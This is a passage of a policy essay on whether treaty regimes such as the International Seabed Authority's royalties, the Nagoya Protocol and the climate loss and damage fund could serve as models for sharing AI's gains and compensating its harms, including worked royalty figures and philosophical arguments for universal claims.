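# International Benefit-Sharing and Compensation Regimes as Templates for Sharing AI Gains and Compensating AI Harms

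## Sharing gains and compensating harms across borders

International benefit-sharing and compensation regimes are treaties, agencies and funds that transfer money or other help from some countries to others because of an activity that affects them both. Some share gains, such as a company's earnings from a resource to which people elsewhere have a claim, while others compensate for damage. Governments have set up such regimes for the genes of plants and microbes, metals on the ocean floor, and the losses that climate change causes in poorer countries. Researchers and officials now ask whether similar arrangements could work for artificial intelligence (AI), which a few companies develop and people in nearly every country use.

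### Five terms

Debates on this subject depend on five terms that people often use interchangeably. A hypothetical copper mine on a river, just upstream of a border, can show how they differ.

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity causes for people who have no part in deciding on it, and who are neither compensated for the cost nor charged for the benefit. For example, if waste from a mine kills fish across the border and nobody compensates the families who fish there, their loss is an externality.

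Benefit sharing means passing part of the gains from a resource or technology to people or states who do not own or control it. The mining company would be sharing benefits if it gave two per cent of its sales to the downstream country, even though the ore lies wholly upstream and even if nobody downstream had been harmed. Lawyers often require more than a transfer. Morgera's (2015) *Study on experiences gained with the development and implementation* of the Nagoya Protocol, one of the regimes described below, treats benefit sharing as a process in which the parties work out together what the benefits are and who gets them. The beneficiaries must also be a wider group than those who take part in the activity. A payment that the mining company made unasked, in an amount it chose alone, would not meet this standard.

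Compensation is payment meant to make up for a harm that has occurred. If the fishing families lose a season's catch worth $3 million, compensation is $3 million, paid to them rather than to the neighboring village that lives by weaving.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm that the law holds someone responsible for. Compensation does not require liability, since the company may pay the families to keep the peace while denying that it did anything wrong. If the company is liable, a court or tribunal can order it to pay. Under an ordinary fault rule, the families would have to show that the company was careless, for instance by leaving a cracked dam unrepaired. Under strict liability, they need only show that the waste came from the mine.

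Development aid is money or help that a government chooses to give a poorer country. The upstream government might pay for a clinic downstream, but it could do so even if there were no mine, and it could stop next year. Benefit sharing rests on a claim that the recipient can press, so Morgera's study leaves out ordinary international funds, which overlap only in part with the legal idea. Aid and benefit sharing are easy to confuse in practice, because governments can give a fund any name and still pay into it only when they choose.

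### Why gains and harms pose different problems

Anyone who claims a share of a gain has to explain why people who do not own its source should get part of the proceeds. The downstream country might argue that the ore belonged to both peoples before anyone drew the border, or that the mine cannot run without downstream water, for which it could charge. The first argument would give it an owner's claim to a share of all the proceeds, while the second would give it a supplier's claim to what the water is worth.

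The claim then needs a levy base, the quantity used to calculate the payment, and the choice of base can matter more than the rate. Suppose the mine sells 50,000 tonnes of copper in a year at $10,000 a tonne, for $500 million in revenue and $40 million in profit. A two per cent levy brings in $10 million on revenue but only $800,000 on profit. A flat charge of $200 a tonne also brings in $10 million. If the price of copper halves while output and costs stay the same, the levy on revenue falls to $5 million and the levy on profit falls to nothing, because the mine is losing money. The charge per tonne still comes to $10 million, which may be enough to close the mine. Outsiders must also be able to check the base. They can count tonnes on a quay, but a company with subsidiaries in several countries has some freedom over where it reports its profits.

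Compensating a harm requires neither of these things. The loss determines the amount. The families do need to prove that the fish died, that the mine's waste killed them and not the tannery's ten kilometres upstream, and that they lost money as a result. They also need a solvent defendant and a court whose orders can be enforced across the border. When a harm has many causes, the cause of a particular loss may be impossible to prove. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, for example, so no flood can be traced to a single emitter.

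The size of a harm also isn't tied to the size of a gain. A mine that never turned a profit can still poison a river. Gains tend to arrive every year in predictable amounts, while large harms are rare and sudden. A scheme that collects a share of profits could therefore be working as intended and still have almost no money when a disaster happens.

### Three existing regimes

The oldest of the three regimes governs the Area, the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 makes the Area the common heritage of mankind, so no state may own it and its use must benefit all. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), an agency in Kingston, Jamaica, controls mining there. It is meant to collect royalties, which are payments to a resource's owner, usually a percentage of the value extracted or sold. According to the ISA's *About ISA*, the Area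 covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans, and the agency came into existence on 16 November 1994, when the Convention entered into force. As of February 2026 it had 172 members, made up of 171 states and the European Union. The members form an Assembly, which elects a Council of 36. Companies have contracts to explore, but no mining has taken place so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. In July 2026 the Council delayed the mining rules again, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

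The Nagoya Protocol sets rules on access and benefit-sharing (ABS) for genetic resources, such as a soil bacterium from which a drug company develops an antibiotic. The user must get the provider country's consent and share the benefits on terms both sides agree. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), writing for a law firm, trace the Protocol to the idea that commercial use of materials from nature should bring fair benefits to the countries that provide and protect them. Governments adopted it in Nagoya, Japan, on 29 October 2010 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it entered into force on 12 October 2014. The Convention's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* lists 143 parties, the newest being Armenia. A meeting of all the parties governs the Protocol but does not normally handle the money, which passes from user to provider under a separate contract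 each time.

Loss and damage is climate harm that cutting emissions and adapting have not prevented, such as a harvest destroyed by drought or a village lost to the sea. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) helps developing countries that are particularly vulnerable to such harm. Governments agreed to create it at the annual UN climate conference in November 2022 and adopted its governing instrument at the next one, in Dubai. A Board runs the fund, which has no members of its own. The Board answers to the parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the Paris Agreement, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, multiple NGOs* (2026) counted 198 parties to the convention and 194 to the agreement. The World Bank hosts the fund's secretariat and looks after its money for an interim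 period of four years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), and the Philippines hosts the Board.

### Six questions to put to any regime

These regimes are so different that comparing them, or asking what a regime for AI would have to settle, requires a common set of questions.

1. Who pays?
2. On what base?
3. What triggers payment?
4. Who receives?
5. Who decides?
6. What happens to those who refuse?

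Whether a regime has a base for calculating payments depends largely on who pays. Companies pay under the seabed and Nagoya regimes, and what a company owes has to be calculated as a percentage or quantity of something. Governments finance the loss and damage fund, and no formula sets how much each gives.

The trigger is the event that makes a promised payment due. For the seabed, it is commercial mining. Nobody has begun mining commercially, so the ISA, in full operation since June 1996, has had no royalties to distribute. Triggers for compensating harms are harder to write. At the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, some developing countries wanted the loss and damage fund to work out procedures for paying quickly after an extreme event. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the parties could not agree even to mention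 such procedures by name in their decision.

Recipients vary as well. Under Nagoya, a provider country can show that the plant came from its territory. Seabed royalties are for humankind as a whole, so somebody has to choose which states or projects receive them on its behalf. A payment to a government may not reach the people on whose behalf the government claimed it. Morgera's definition of benefit sharing allows for this by including fairness between states and their indigenous peoples and local communities, as well as fairness among states.

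The Nagoya Protocol leaves most decisions to the two parties to each contract, while the ISA divides the 36 seats on its Council among groups of states (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Half the seats are allocated by geographical balance. Of the other 18, four go to large consumers or importers of the relevant metals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters and six to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked and island states. This guarantees seats to states with a lot of money at stake.

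One of the four consumer seats is open to the United States, as the state that had the world's largest economy when the Convention entered into force. The United States was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998 and has not been a member since, although it is the third-largest consumer of the metals, after China and Indonesia. This makes it a hold-out, meaning a state or company that stays outside a regime whose purpose depends on its taking part. It is also outside the Nagoya Protocol and the Paris Agreement. In February 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It will then be outside the seabed, genetic-resource and climate regimes, all of which include China.

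### Why AI raises the matter

That split matters because of where AI companies are. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are mainly in the United States and China. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Use is far more spread out. The main chatbots are available in most countries, and Clare, Manning and Dennis note in a summary of the same report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models, hundreds of millions of times in all. Harm can spread just as far, for instance when a criminal in one country uses a model built in another to break into a hospital's computers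 in a third.

People outside the two main host countries therefore bear the externalities of decisions they have no part in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, a study of the chips that AI depends on, mentions the argument that everyone should share in the benefits of AI development because everyone bears some of its risk. It also gives another reading of international agreements, in which benefits are one side of a deal. Its example is the Nagoya Protocol, which is roughly a payment for genetic resources. The argument from risk is more morally compelling, but a deal gives the richer side a reason to keep paying, while the argument from risk leaves open what a country could withhold if the payments stopped.

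Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This is much looser than Morgera's notion. It requires no claim, no levy and no say for the recipients, and it covers computing power and access to models as well as money. The definition is deliberately loose because the GovAI report is meant to cover people who want different things, from UN bodies concerned with poverty to American officials who want other countries to use American AI and not Chinese. A subsidised sale that wins a market for an American company could count, though by the definitions given earlier it is closer to aid or trade policy. The definition also covers only gains. Harm appears in the report mainly as something that wider access to AI might make worse, and compensation for it is a separate matter.

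The sharing may also not need to be organised. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively, through markets, from those that are distributed on purpose, and Dennis and colleagues accept that markets might spread the benefits unaided. But *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI development, on its present course, could exclude billions of people from its benefits. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Markets have quickly spread chatbots among people who have a phone and an internet connection, and cheaper models should help them reach more of those people. But markets give these users no share of the companies' profits and little influence over what the companies build. They also do nothing for people injured by someone else's use of AI, because the price the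 user paid did not include the cost of the injury.

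## The claim that a resource belongs to everyone

If the people downstream of the copper mine say that the ore belonged to both peoples before anyone drew the border, they are making a claim as owners. Governments have made the same kind of claim on behalf of all humanity to the minerals of the deep seabed, calling them the "common heritage of mankind". *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) notes that the Law of the Sea Convention uses the term without defining it, and cites a legal scholar's list of its features: nobody may appropriate the resource, and states manage it together, share the benefits, use it only for peaceful purposes, and conserve it for later generations. Of these, shared management and shared benefits caused nearly all the trouble.

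### How the idea entered the law

For about three centuries, lawyers had treated the open ocean as something anyone could use and no one could own. The rule suits ships better than mining, because a company that spends years surveying a patch of seabed wants to keep rivals off it. By the mid-1960s the problem looked urgent because of manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps rich in metal that lie on the ocean floor about five kilometres down.

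On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that he expected a scramble for the seabed larger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, with the proceeds going to "less than a handful of nations" (United Nations, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). He relied on a 1965 book by John Mero, which estimated that the nodules of the Pacific alone would supply the world with copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, against 40 years for the known reserves on land. Pardo proposed a treaty and an agency that would control the seabed "as a trustee for all countries". Odunton (2012), then head of the ISA, said that no statement had had a greater impact on the rule of law in the oceans.

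The idea was older than the speech, and two American presidents endorsed versions of it. The Thai president of a 1958 conference on the law of the sea called the sea the common heritage of mankind, and in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called the deep seas "the legacy of all human beings". In May 1970 President Richard Nixon proposed a treaty under which states would regard seabed resources as common heritage and collect "substantial mineral royalties", mainly for aid to developing countries.

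On 17 December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources common heritage, and called on states to share the benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. Despite this wording, states seriously disagreed about the concept. In 1969 some delegations had dismissed it as "devoid of legal content", a charge Brazil's delegate tried to rebut. That year the Assembly had also passed a resolution, by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions, against any seabed mining until states agreed on a regime. The United States replied that the resolution was not binding and that mining was a lawful use of the high seas in the meantime. It accepted the term "common heritage", and even the payments, but denied that anyone needed permission to mine.

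### What Part XI promised

Negotiations on a full treaty began in 1973 and lasted nine years. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted the ISA to do all the mining itself, through its own company called the Enterprise, and to give each state one vote. The industrialized states wanted the ISA to license their companies and have few discretionary powers, and they wanted an effective veto over its decisions.

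In April 1976, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a compromise that became known as the parallel system. A company that wanted to mine would submit two sites. The ISA would choose one to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company would mine the other. Because the company would not know which site it would keep, it would have no reason to offer a bad one.

The Group of 77 pointed out that a reserved site is useless to anyone without ships and money. So in September 1976 Kissinger also offered to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to help finance it so that it could start mining at about the same time as private companies.

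Part XI of the resulting treaty, the 1982 Convention, deals with the seabed. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* gives the basic articles. Article 137 vests all rights in the resources in "mankind as a whole", with the ISA acting on its behalf. Article 140 requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole and that the ISA share the financial gains equitably. The terms for miners were more contentious. Contractors had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. States had to help fund the Enterprise, and a ceiling on production protected countries that mined the same metals on land. A later Review Conference could amend the system, and its amendments could bind states that had rejected them.

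By the time the text was nearly finished, Ronald Reagan was president. His administration objected to almost all of this, including the revenue-sharing that Nixon had proposed, and complained that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the ISA's Council. In 1982 it submitted sixty-eight pages of amendments. The Group of 77 considered them for two days and refused to negotiate on them. The United States in turn rejected a compromise drafted by a group of mostly smaller Western countries. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it.

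The developing countries had won the treaty text they wanted, but not the support of the countries whose companies hoped to mine the seabed. Between 1980 and 1985 the United States, West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed laws to license their own companies to mine there, and they agreed to respect one another's claims. By 1989 the Convention had 42 ratifications, all from developing countries except Iceland's, and Nandan and colleagues note that these states together paid only 4 per cent of the UN budget.

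### What the 1994 Agreement took away

The sides came back together because the Soviet bloc fell apart and because private investment in seabed mining almost stopped, making the disputed wealth seem more distant. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks that ran for fifteen rounds. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an Agreement on implementing Part XI. The Agreement in fact rewrote Part XI, because it prevails wherever the two texts conflict.

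The developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer, the subsidy for the Enterprise, the production ceiling and the power to amend the system over a state's objection. The treaty still provides for the Enterprise, but it must begin through joint ventures run on commercial principles, and it has never mined anything. Groups of states with large interests can block decisions in the Council, so the developing countries also lost the hope of governing the seabed by simple majority. In return they kept Articles 136 to 140, the reserved sites and a promise of help for land-based producers hurt by seabed mining, and they got a treaty that rich states would join and pay for.

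The industrialized states gained guaranteed access for any qualified company and a financial system meant to be fair to miners. Those that joined gave up the option of mining under their own laws alone and accepted that their companies would owe something to everyone else. Negotiators had made many of these changes for the sake of the United States, which signed the Agreement but never ratified it.

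Nandan chaired the group that drafted the Agreement, and the history he co-wrote describes it as removing troublesome elements. A Group of 77 delegate in 1974 might have called it a surrender. The states with the ships and the money could wait, while the other side had more to lose from a treaty without them. The two sides settled while nobody was mining, which made concessions easier to make. A dispute over the mining rules, and over American plans to proceed without the ISA, has since reopened part of that settlement.

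### Testing the argument on the Moon and on AI

Stripped of its history, the case for common heritage has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody owned the resource beforehand.
2. Nobody produced it, or else everybody did.
3. If private parties take it, they shut others out.
4. So everyone has a claim to the gains.

The argument that a resource belongs to everyone because nobody owns it needs the further premise that unowned things belong to all of us jointly, and not to whoever gets there first. Nobody owns the fish in the open ocean, yet the boat that catches them keeps them. The United States disputed the joint-ownership premise when it called seabed mining a freedom of the high seas.

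The Moon satisfies the three premises about as well as anything could. Nobody owns it, nobody made it, and its most useful places, such as those with ice near the poles, are so few that early arrivals could occupy them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up a regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and no state that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon has ratified it. Since 2015, American law has let US companies own what they extract in space. The treaty's failure does not refute the argument, but it shows that even a good argument achieves little without the agreement of those able to mine.

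AI models, unlike seabed minerals, fail the first premise, because companies built them with their own chips and staff and have held them as private property from the start. Timing also matters. In 1947 an American study group, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, proposed that the United Nations administer Antarctica. It thought this should not be too difficult if governments acted promptly, because no power yet had important interests there. Pardo made his claim for the seabed before anyone had mined it. Anyone who makes the same claim to AI now is making it against companies that have already spent many billions of dollars.

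The writing that companies train their models on is a harder case. Nobody owns the facts and ideas in it, or the books whose copyright has expired, but much of the rest belongs to particular people. A novelist in Lagos whose books were used in training has a grievance as a supplier who wants a fee, and humanity has no obvious part in that claim. States could make a supplier's claim too, as they did when they chose national ownership of genetic resources over common heritage.

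The second premise holds better for training data than for models, but it is ambiguous about whether nobody made the resource or everybody did. Equal shares look natural if nobody made it, because nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. If everybody made it, shares should presumably follow contributions, which are very unequal. English speakers with internet connections wrote far more of the usable text than herders in Niger did, so paying by contribution would send much of the money back to rich countries.

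Once one ship lifts a nodule, no other ship can have it, but a poem used to train one company's model is still there for another company to use. People in most countries have already downloaded open models, which they can run without asking anyone. Exclusion from frontier AI comes from the cost of chips and from decisions to keep models private. Such secrecy can do great harm. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the 1600s and hid them for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. But the Chamberlens took nothing from a common store. If they did wrong, it was by withholding help, and that complaint does not depend on common ownership.

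So the only part of the seabed argument that applies to AI is the idea that everyone helped to make it.

### Five other routes to a universal claim

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they define as technology that transforms many parts of life and can create enormous value. Their case does not rest on prior ownership. They offer five arguments and admit that none is sufficient alone.

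The argument from human rights starts from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. On this argument, people have a claim to a technology if they need it to secure health, food or education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh largely grant that AI is not yet necessary for most of these things, but they argue that a technology may give rise to claims by being the best feasible means, even if it is not the only one. They answer the objection that human rights bind states and not engineers by arguing that when states fail, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. They also concede that the claim ends once everyone's basic needs are met.

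Their argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that if you can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to yourself, you ought to do it. Frontier AI is very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that cost should be measured against the size of the benefit, and that even billions look small compared with gains to the whole world. I doubt many investors would accept this, since it makes almost any sacrifice minor if the good is large enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers count the absolute cost, and they leave the question partly open.

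A third argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If that is unfair, those who can reduce the unfairness should do so. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for doing this through technology, rather than simply by sending money, because technology has a strong effect on growth and rich countries are not sending the money.

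The argument closest to common heritage concerns the "global tree of knowledge" and has two versions. In the first, science is a practice that people have kept up over many generations on the understanding that those who use the shared knowledge also add to it. AI developers use it heavily, from Boole's logic to the text of the internet, so they owe something back. Publishing their research may not be enough, or may be dangerous, in which case they should return the benefit in some other form.

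In the best-known objection, Robert Nozick argues that if your neighbours put on a public entertainment that you happen to overhear, you do not owe them a day's work, even if you enjoyed it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies, unlike the person who overhears, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A critic can still say that developers were born into a world that had this practice and never agreed to join it. The reply is that this casts much more doubt on whether others may force developers to contribute than on whether fairness requires them to.

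In a footnote to this reply, they allow that a person might have a duty to contribute even though it would be wrong to force them to. A royalty is compulsory, so on that reading the argument would support a company's voluntary pledge but not a treaty that forced the company to pay. This will not trouble someone who accepts ordinary taxation, since governments force people to pay for roads and schools they never agreed to. But no government has that power across borders, so the companies' home states would have to use their own power to collect the royalty.

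The second version of the tree of knowledge argument concerns people alive now. Miners dig the minerals, teachers train the engineers, taxpayers fund the universities, and everyone who contributes should get something back. It is unclear whether this includes fishers, small children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. This is reasonable as administration but weak as proof that every person has earned a share. For children, they rely instead on the need to keep the whole system of knowledge healthy.

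Almost every modern industry, including pharmaceuticals and phone manufacturing, also relies on shared science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that their argument reaches beyond AI, since it covers all transformative technology, but this means it cannot justify a levy on AI that other industries escape. A special charge on AI needs a further reason, such as unusually large profits or risks.

Their last argument is that we should demand justice of the world economy for the same reasons philosophers demand it of a state. The world economy binds people together through trade, its rules are enforced by sanctions, and it shapes people's lives without their consent. How much justice to demand is disputed, but they think the present system fails even modest standards, since hunger affects about 650 million people. They place the first duty to repair it on rich states and those who gain most from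 it, and they count AI companies as beneficiaries with unusual power to help.

Together, the five arguments make a good case against letting developers keep all the benefits for themselves. They do not settle how much anyone is owed or require any particular institution, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave room for inventors to receive far more than others. Broad market access could satisfy the claim where prices do not shut people out, so a company with a free chatbot might say that it has already complied. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets will be enough, because many people lack the infrastructure to use AI at all. Article 140 left no room for this dispute, because it named an agency and required it to share the money.

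### Does a share bring a vote?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the right to benefit from any right to decide how the technology is governed, though they think the second right is probably real too. Many delegates at the Law of the Sea conference thought the two were inseparable. According to the United Nations record, one delegate argued in 1974 that the heritage would be "common in name only" if the superpowers or monopolies controlled mining, and called for an assembly of all states to hold the main powers.

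If the claim is that everyone owns the resource, it implies that everyone should have a say in how it is used, because owners normally decide what happens to their property. The other arguments support such a say much less clearly. A sick person's right to medicine doesn't include a seat on the drug company's board, and someone who is owed a return for teaching an engineer has no say over what the engineer builds.

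Joint owners can have little control over what they own. The beneficiaries of a trust own the gains in a sense, while the trustee runs the business. Pardo's plan worked in a similar way. He rejected the United Nations as manager because the countries able to mine would never accept a body in which small states had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union. The 1994 Agreement went further in this direction, with developing countries keeping the title but giving up most of the control.

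A beneficiary does need some powers, though. Someone has to be able to inspect the accounts, challenge the calculation and sue a trustee who does not pay. Without these powers, a share in the gains depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the gains, and is hard to tell apart from aid. For AI, this would mean access to the figures on which a payment rests and a say in the rules for dividing it, but not a vote on which models a company trains.

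Exposure to risk is the better ground for a vote on whether a developer releases a model. A person in Nairobi who never receives a cent from AI may still suffer if a model helps someone attack the city's water system, and so has a reason to want a say in its release. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention exposure to risk only as a possible ground for compensation, in a list of arguments they do not develop. But it supports a claim to govern more directly than any of the five arguments they do develop, and it does not depend on anyone having contributed to human knowledge.

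The seabed talks suggest that a claim to a share of the gains is easier to win than a claim to a share of control. Nixon offered royalties in 1970, and Kissinger accepted that the world should share in the gains. Even the laws that the six industrialized states passed for themselves in the 1980s put a levy on mining, at a much lower rate than the Convention's, and directed the money to a fund for sharing part of the profits with the rest of mankind. Those states were willing to pay something, but they most strongly resisted an agency that could outvote them.

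## Royalties on seabed minerals

The industrialized states were willing to pay something for seabed mining, but it remained unsettled how much a company should pay, what the payment should be based on, and how the ISA should divide the money. In 2014 the ISA began writing the mining rules that would settle these questions, and it has regularly missed its deadlines, according to Mongabay.

### What a mining company would owe

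A company needs one contract from the ISA to explore a site and a later one to mine it. The mining contract would set the royalty. The 1982 Convention specified the rates. A miner could pay 5 per cent of the market value of its metal for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or it could pay a smaller charge, of 2 and then 4 per cent, plus between 35 and 70 per cent of its net proceeds. The 1994 Agreement dropped these rates and kept only principles, chiefly that payments should fall within the range that miners on land pay for similar minerals.

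The ISA's Council has been negotiating new terms. *The Chair's further revised draft text on Part VII, Appendix IV* (Myklebust, 2023) set out the position that the Council's working group on finance had reached. From the start of commercial production, a company would pay a royalty on all ore that it sells or that is "removed without sale" from its site. Otherwise, a company could stockpile nodules, or pass them to a refinery it owns, and report no sales.

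The royalty is charged on the value of the metals in the ore, which is roughly the tonnes of ore times the metal in each tonne times the market price, added up for nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Using market prices stops a miner from shrinking the royalty by selling nodules cheaply to a sister company. Market prices work well for nickel, copper and cobalt, which trade on exchanges, but less well for manganese, the most plentiful metal in a nodule, because its price depends heavily on the form in which a refinery sells it.

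Delegates have considered a flat rate, a rate that rises after some years, a rate that follows metal prices, and a royalty combined with a share of profits. Most estimates now use a model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the ISA. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, reports that the company in this model pays 2 per cent of the metal's value for five years and 6 per cent afterwards. Greenpeace International, which wants a moratorium on seabed mining, commissioned the study and released it in February 2026.

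The low opening rate gives a company time to recover the cost of its ships and collecting machines. The ISA may also want to change the rates later, since it has to guess them before anyone has mined anything, but a company about to borrow a billion dollars wants to know its royalty for the life of the loan. The rules for changing the rates are still undecided. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that in July 2026 delegates were still discussing which existing contracts a new payment system would cover.

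### The equalisation payment

On land, one government usually collects both the royalty and the tax on profits. In the Area, the royalty goes to the ISA, while the tax goes to the state that sponsors the company and perhaps to other states. A company whose sponsor charges it little tax would pay less in total than a miner on land, or than a rival whose sponsor taxes more. An equalisation payment is meant to remove that advantage.

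Myklebust's text included a proposal from a group of delegations. An independent auditor would first check whether the company receives tax exemptions or subsidies from its sponsor. What it owes, from the sixth year of production, depends on the answer:

- A company with no exemptions or subsidies pays 25 per cent of its profits, minus the taxes and royalties it has already paid to governments.
- A company with either one pays an extra royalty of 8 per cent of the metal's value, minus what it has paid its sponsor.

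Neither payment can fall below zero. Both rates stood in square brackets, which in UN drafting means that delegates had not agreed on them.

Suppose a mine produces metal worth $1.5 billion a year and makes a profit of $300 million. A company without exemptions that pays $30 million in tax would owe the ISA another $45 million, which is 25 per cent of the profit ($75 million) minus the tax. A company with an exemption that pays its sponsor only $5 million would owe $115 million, which is 8 per cent of the metal's value ($120 million) minus the $5 million. The second bill is larger than the ordinary 6 per cent royalty of $90 million on the same mine, so few companies would want an exemption on those terms.

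Each dollar of tax that a contractor pays its sponsor reduces its bill from the ISA by a dollar. A sponsor can therefore raise its tax, up to a point, without increasing the contractor's total payments, because the ISA collects less. The global minimum tax on multinational companies works similarly, and the proposal borrows its definitions of income and tax. If every sponsor responded by taxing its contractors enough, the measure would have achieved its purpose and the ISA would collect nothing from it.

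By July 2026 the ISA had taken the equalisation payment off its list of outstanding issues, though Brazil thought it might need more work.

### Dividing the proceeds

Under proposals from the ISA's Finance Committee, royalties would first cover the ISA's running costs. They would then finance the Enterprise (the ISA's own mining company) and an assistance fund for developing countries that lose income because seabed metal competes with their mines. Member states would share only what remained, with no guaranteed minimum.

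The ISA could share the remainder as cash or put it into a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for research, training and similar projects. Several delegations complained in July 2026 that the fund was getting all the attention, and Costa Rica said discussion of the alternatives had been prevented.

A 2022 ISA study compared cash-payment formulas based on population, national income and vulnerability. In 2025 the economist Dale Squires recommended to the Finance Committee a formula weighted to favour poorer and more vulnerable states. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet applied his formula to the ISA's members and described the effect of the weights as extremely limited.

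Their tables support this. Brazil would receive 3.3 per cent of the money and Malawi about 0.34 per cent. Brazil has roughly ten times as many people, so the two would get about the same amount per person, although the average Brazilian earns more than ten times as much as the average Malawian. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get more than forty times as much per person as Malawi. On these figures, the formula favours very small countries much more than very poor ones.

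### What one mine would pay

A mine that lifts 3 million tonnes of dry nodules a year, a common size in industry plans, would produce metal worth $1.5 billion a year if each tonne held $500 of metal. The table applies the 2 and 6 per cent rates and makes the same deductions as Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet: $13 million a year for the ISA's costs, and a quarter of the royalty for producers on land. The last column gives their estimate for six mines at full output.

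| Per year | One mine, years 1–5 | One mine, later years | Six mines, 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metal | $1,500m | $1,500m | $16,050m |
| Royalty rate | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Royalty | $30m | $90m | $963m |
| Left to share | $9.5m | $54.5m | $709m |
| Average for about 170 states | $56,000 | $320,000 | $4.2m |
| Malawi | $32,000 | $186,000 | $2.4m |

Running costs alone take more than 40 per cent of the royalty in the first five years. Even at the higher rate, Malawi's share of the royalty from one mine is less than a cent per person.

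Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet estimate about $2.7 billion a year from each mine in 2018 dollars, nearly twice the figure assumed here. With the lower figure, six mines would bring Malawi about $1.3 million a year, compared with their estimate of $2.4 million. Greenpeace's interest in making seabed mining look unrewarding does not seem to have lowered the payout estimates.

The slant is clearer in how the study presents the companies' share. It stresses that contractors would keep between 94 and 98 per cent of the revenue. As the study acknowledges, this is before the cost of ships, fuel and refining, so we can infer little from it about how the profit would be divided. The calculation also leaves out the equalisation payment, though the authors do not expect this to change the order of magnitude.

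The study's comparison with fishing is more useful. The Marshall Islands earned an average of $31 million a year by selling access to its tuna, but it could expect about $11,000 a year from the first three seabed mines.

A higher rate would help only a little, because the industry is modest in size and the money would be split among 170 governments. At the 12 per cent in the 1982 text, the average state would get about $720,000 a year from the mine in the example. If the ISA took the entire $1.5 billion, the average would still be under $9 million.

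Some of those governments could be worse off. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about a study in which land-based producers could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would collect that year. Buyers of copper and nickel would gain from the lower prices, so the world as a whole would not bear this loss. But a country such as Zambia, which depends partly on copper, could lose more from lower copper prices than it gains from royalties. The Economic Planning Commission, a body meant to assess such losses, does not yet exist because the Council failed again in July to agree on how to elect it.

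### Article 82 and the outer shelf

The Convention's second royalty, in Article 82, applies to states. A coastal state controls the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where its continental shelf naturally extends. The shelf beyond 200 miles might otherwise have belonged to the Area, and coastal states accepted Article 82 in exchange for keeping it.

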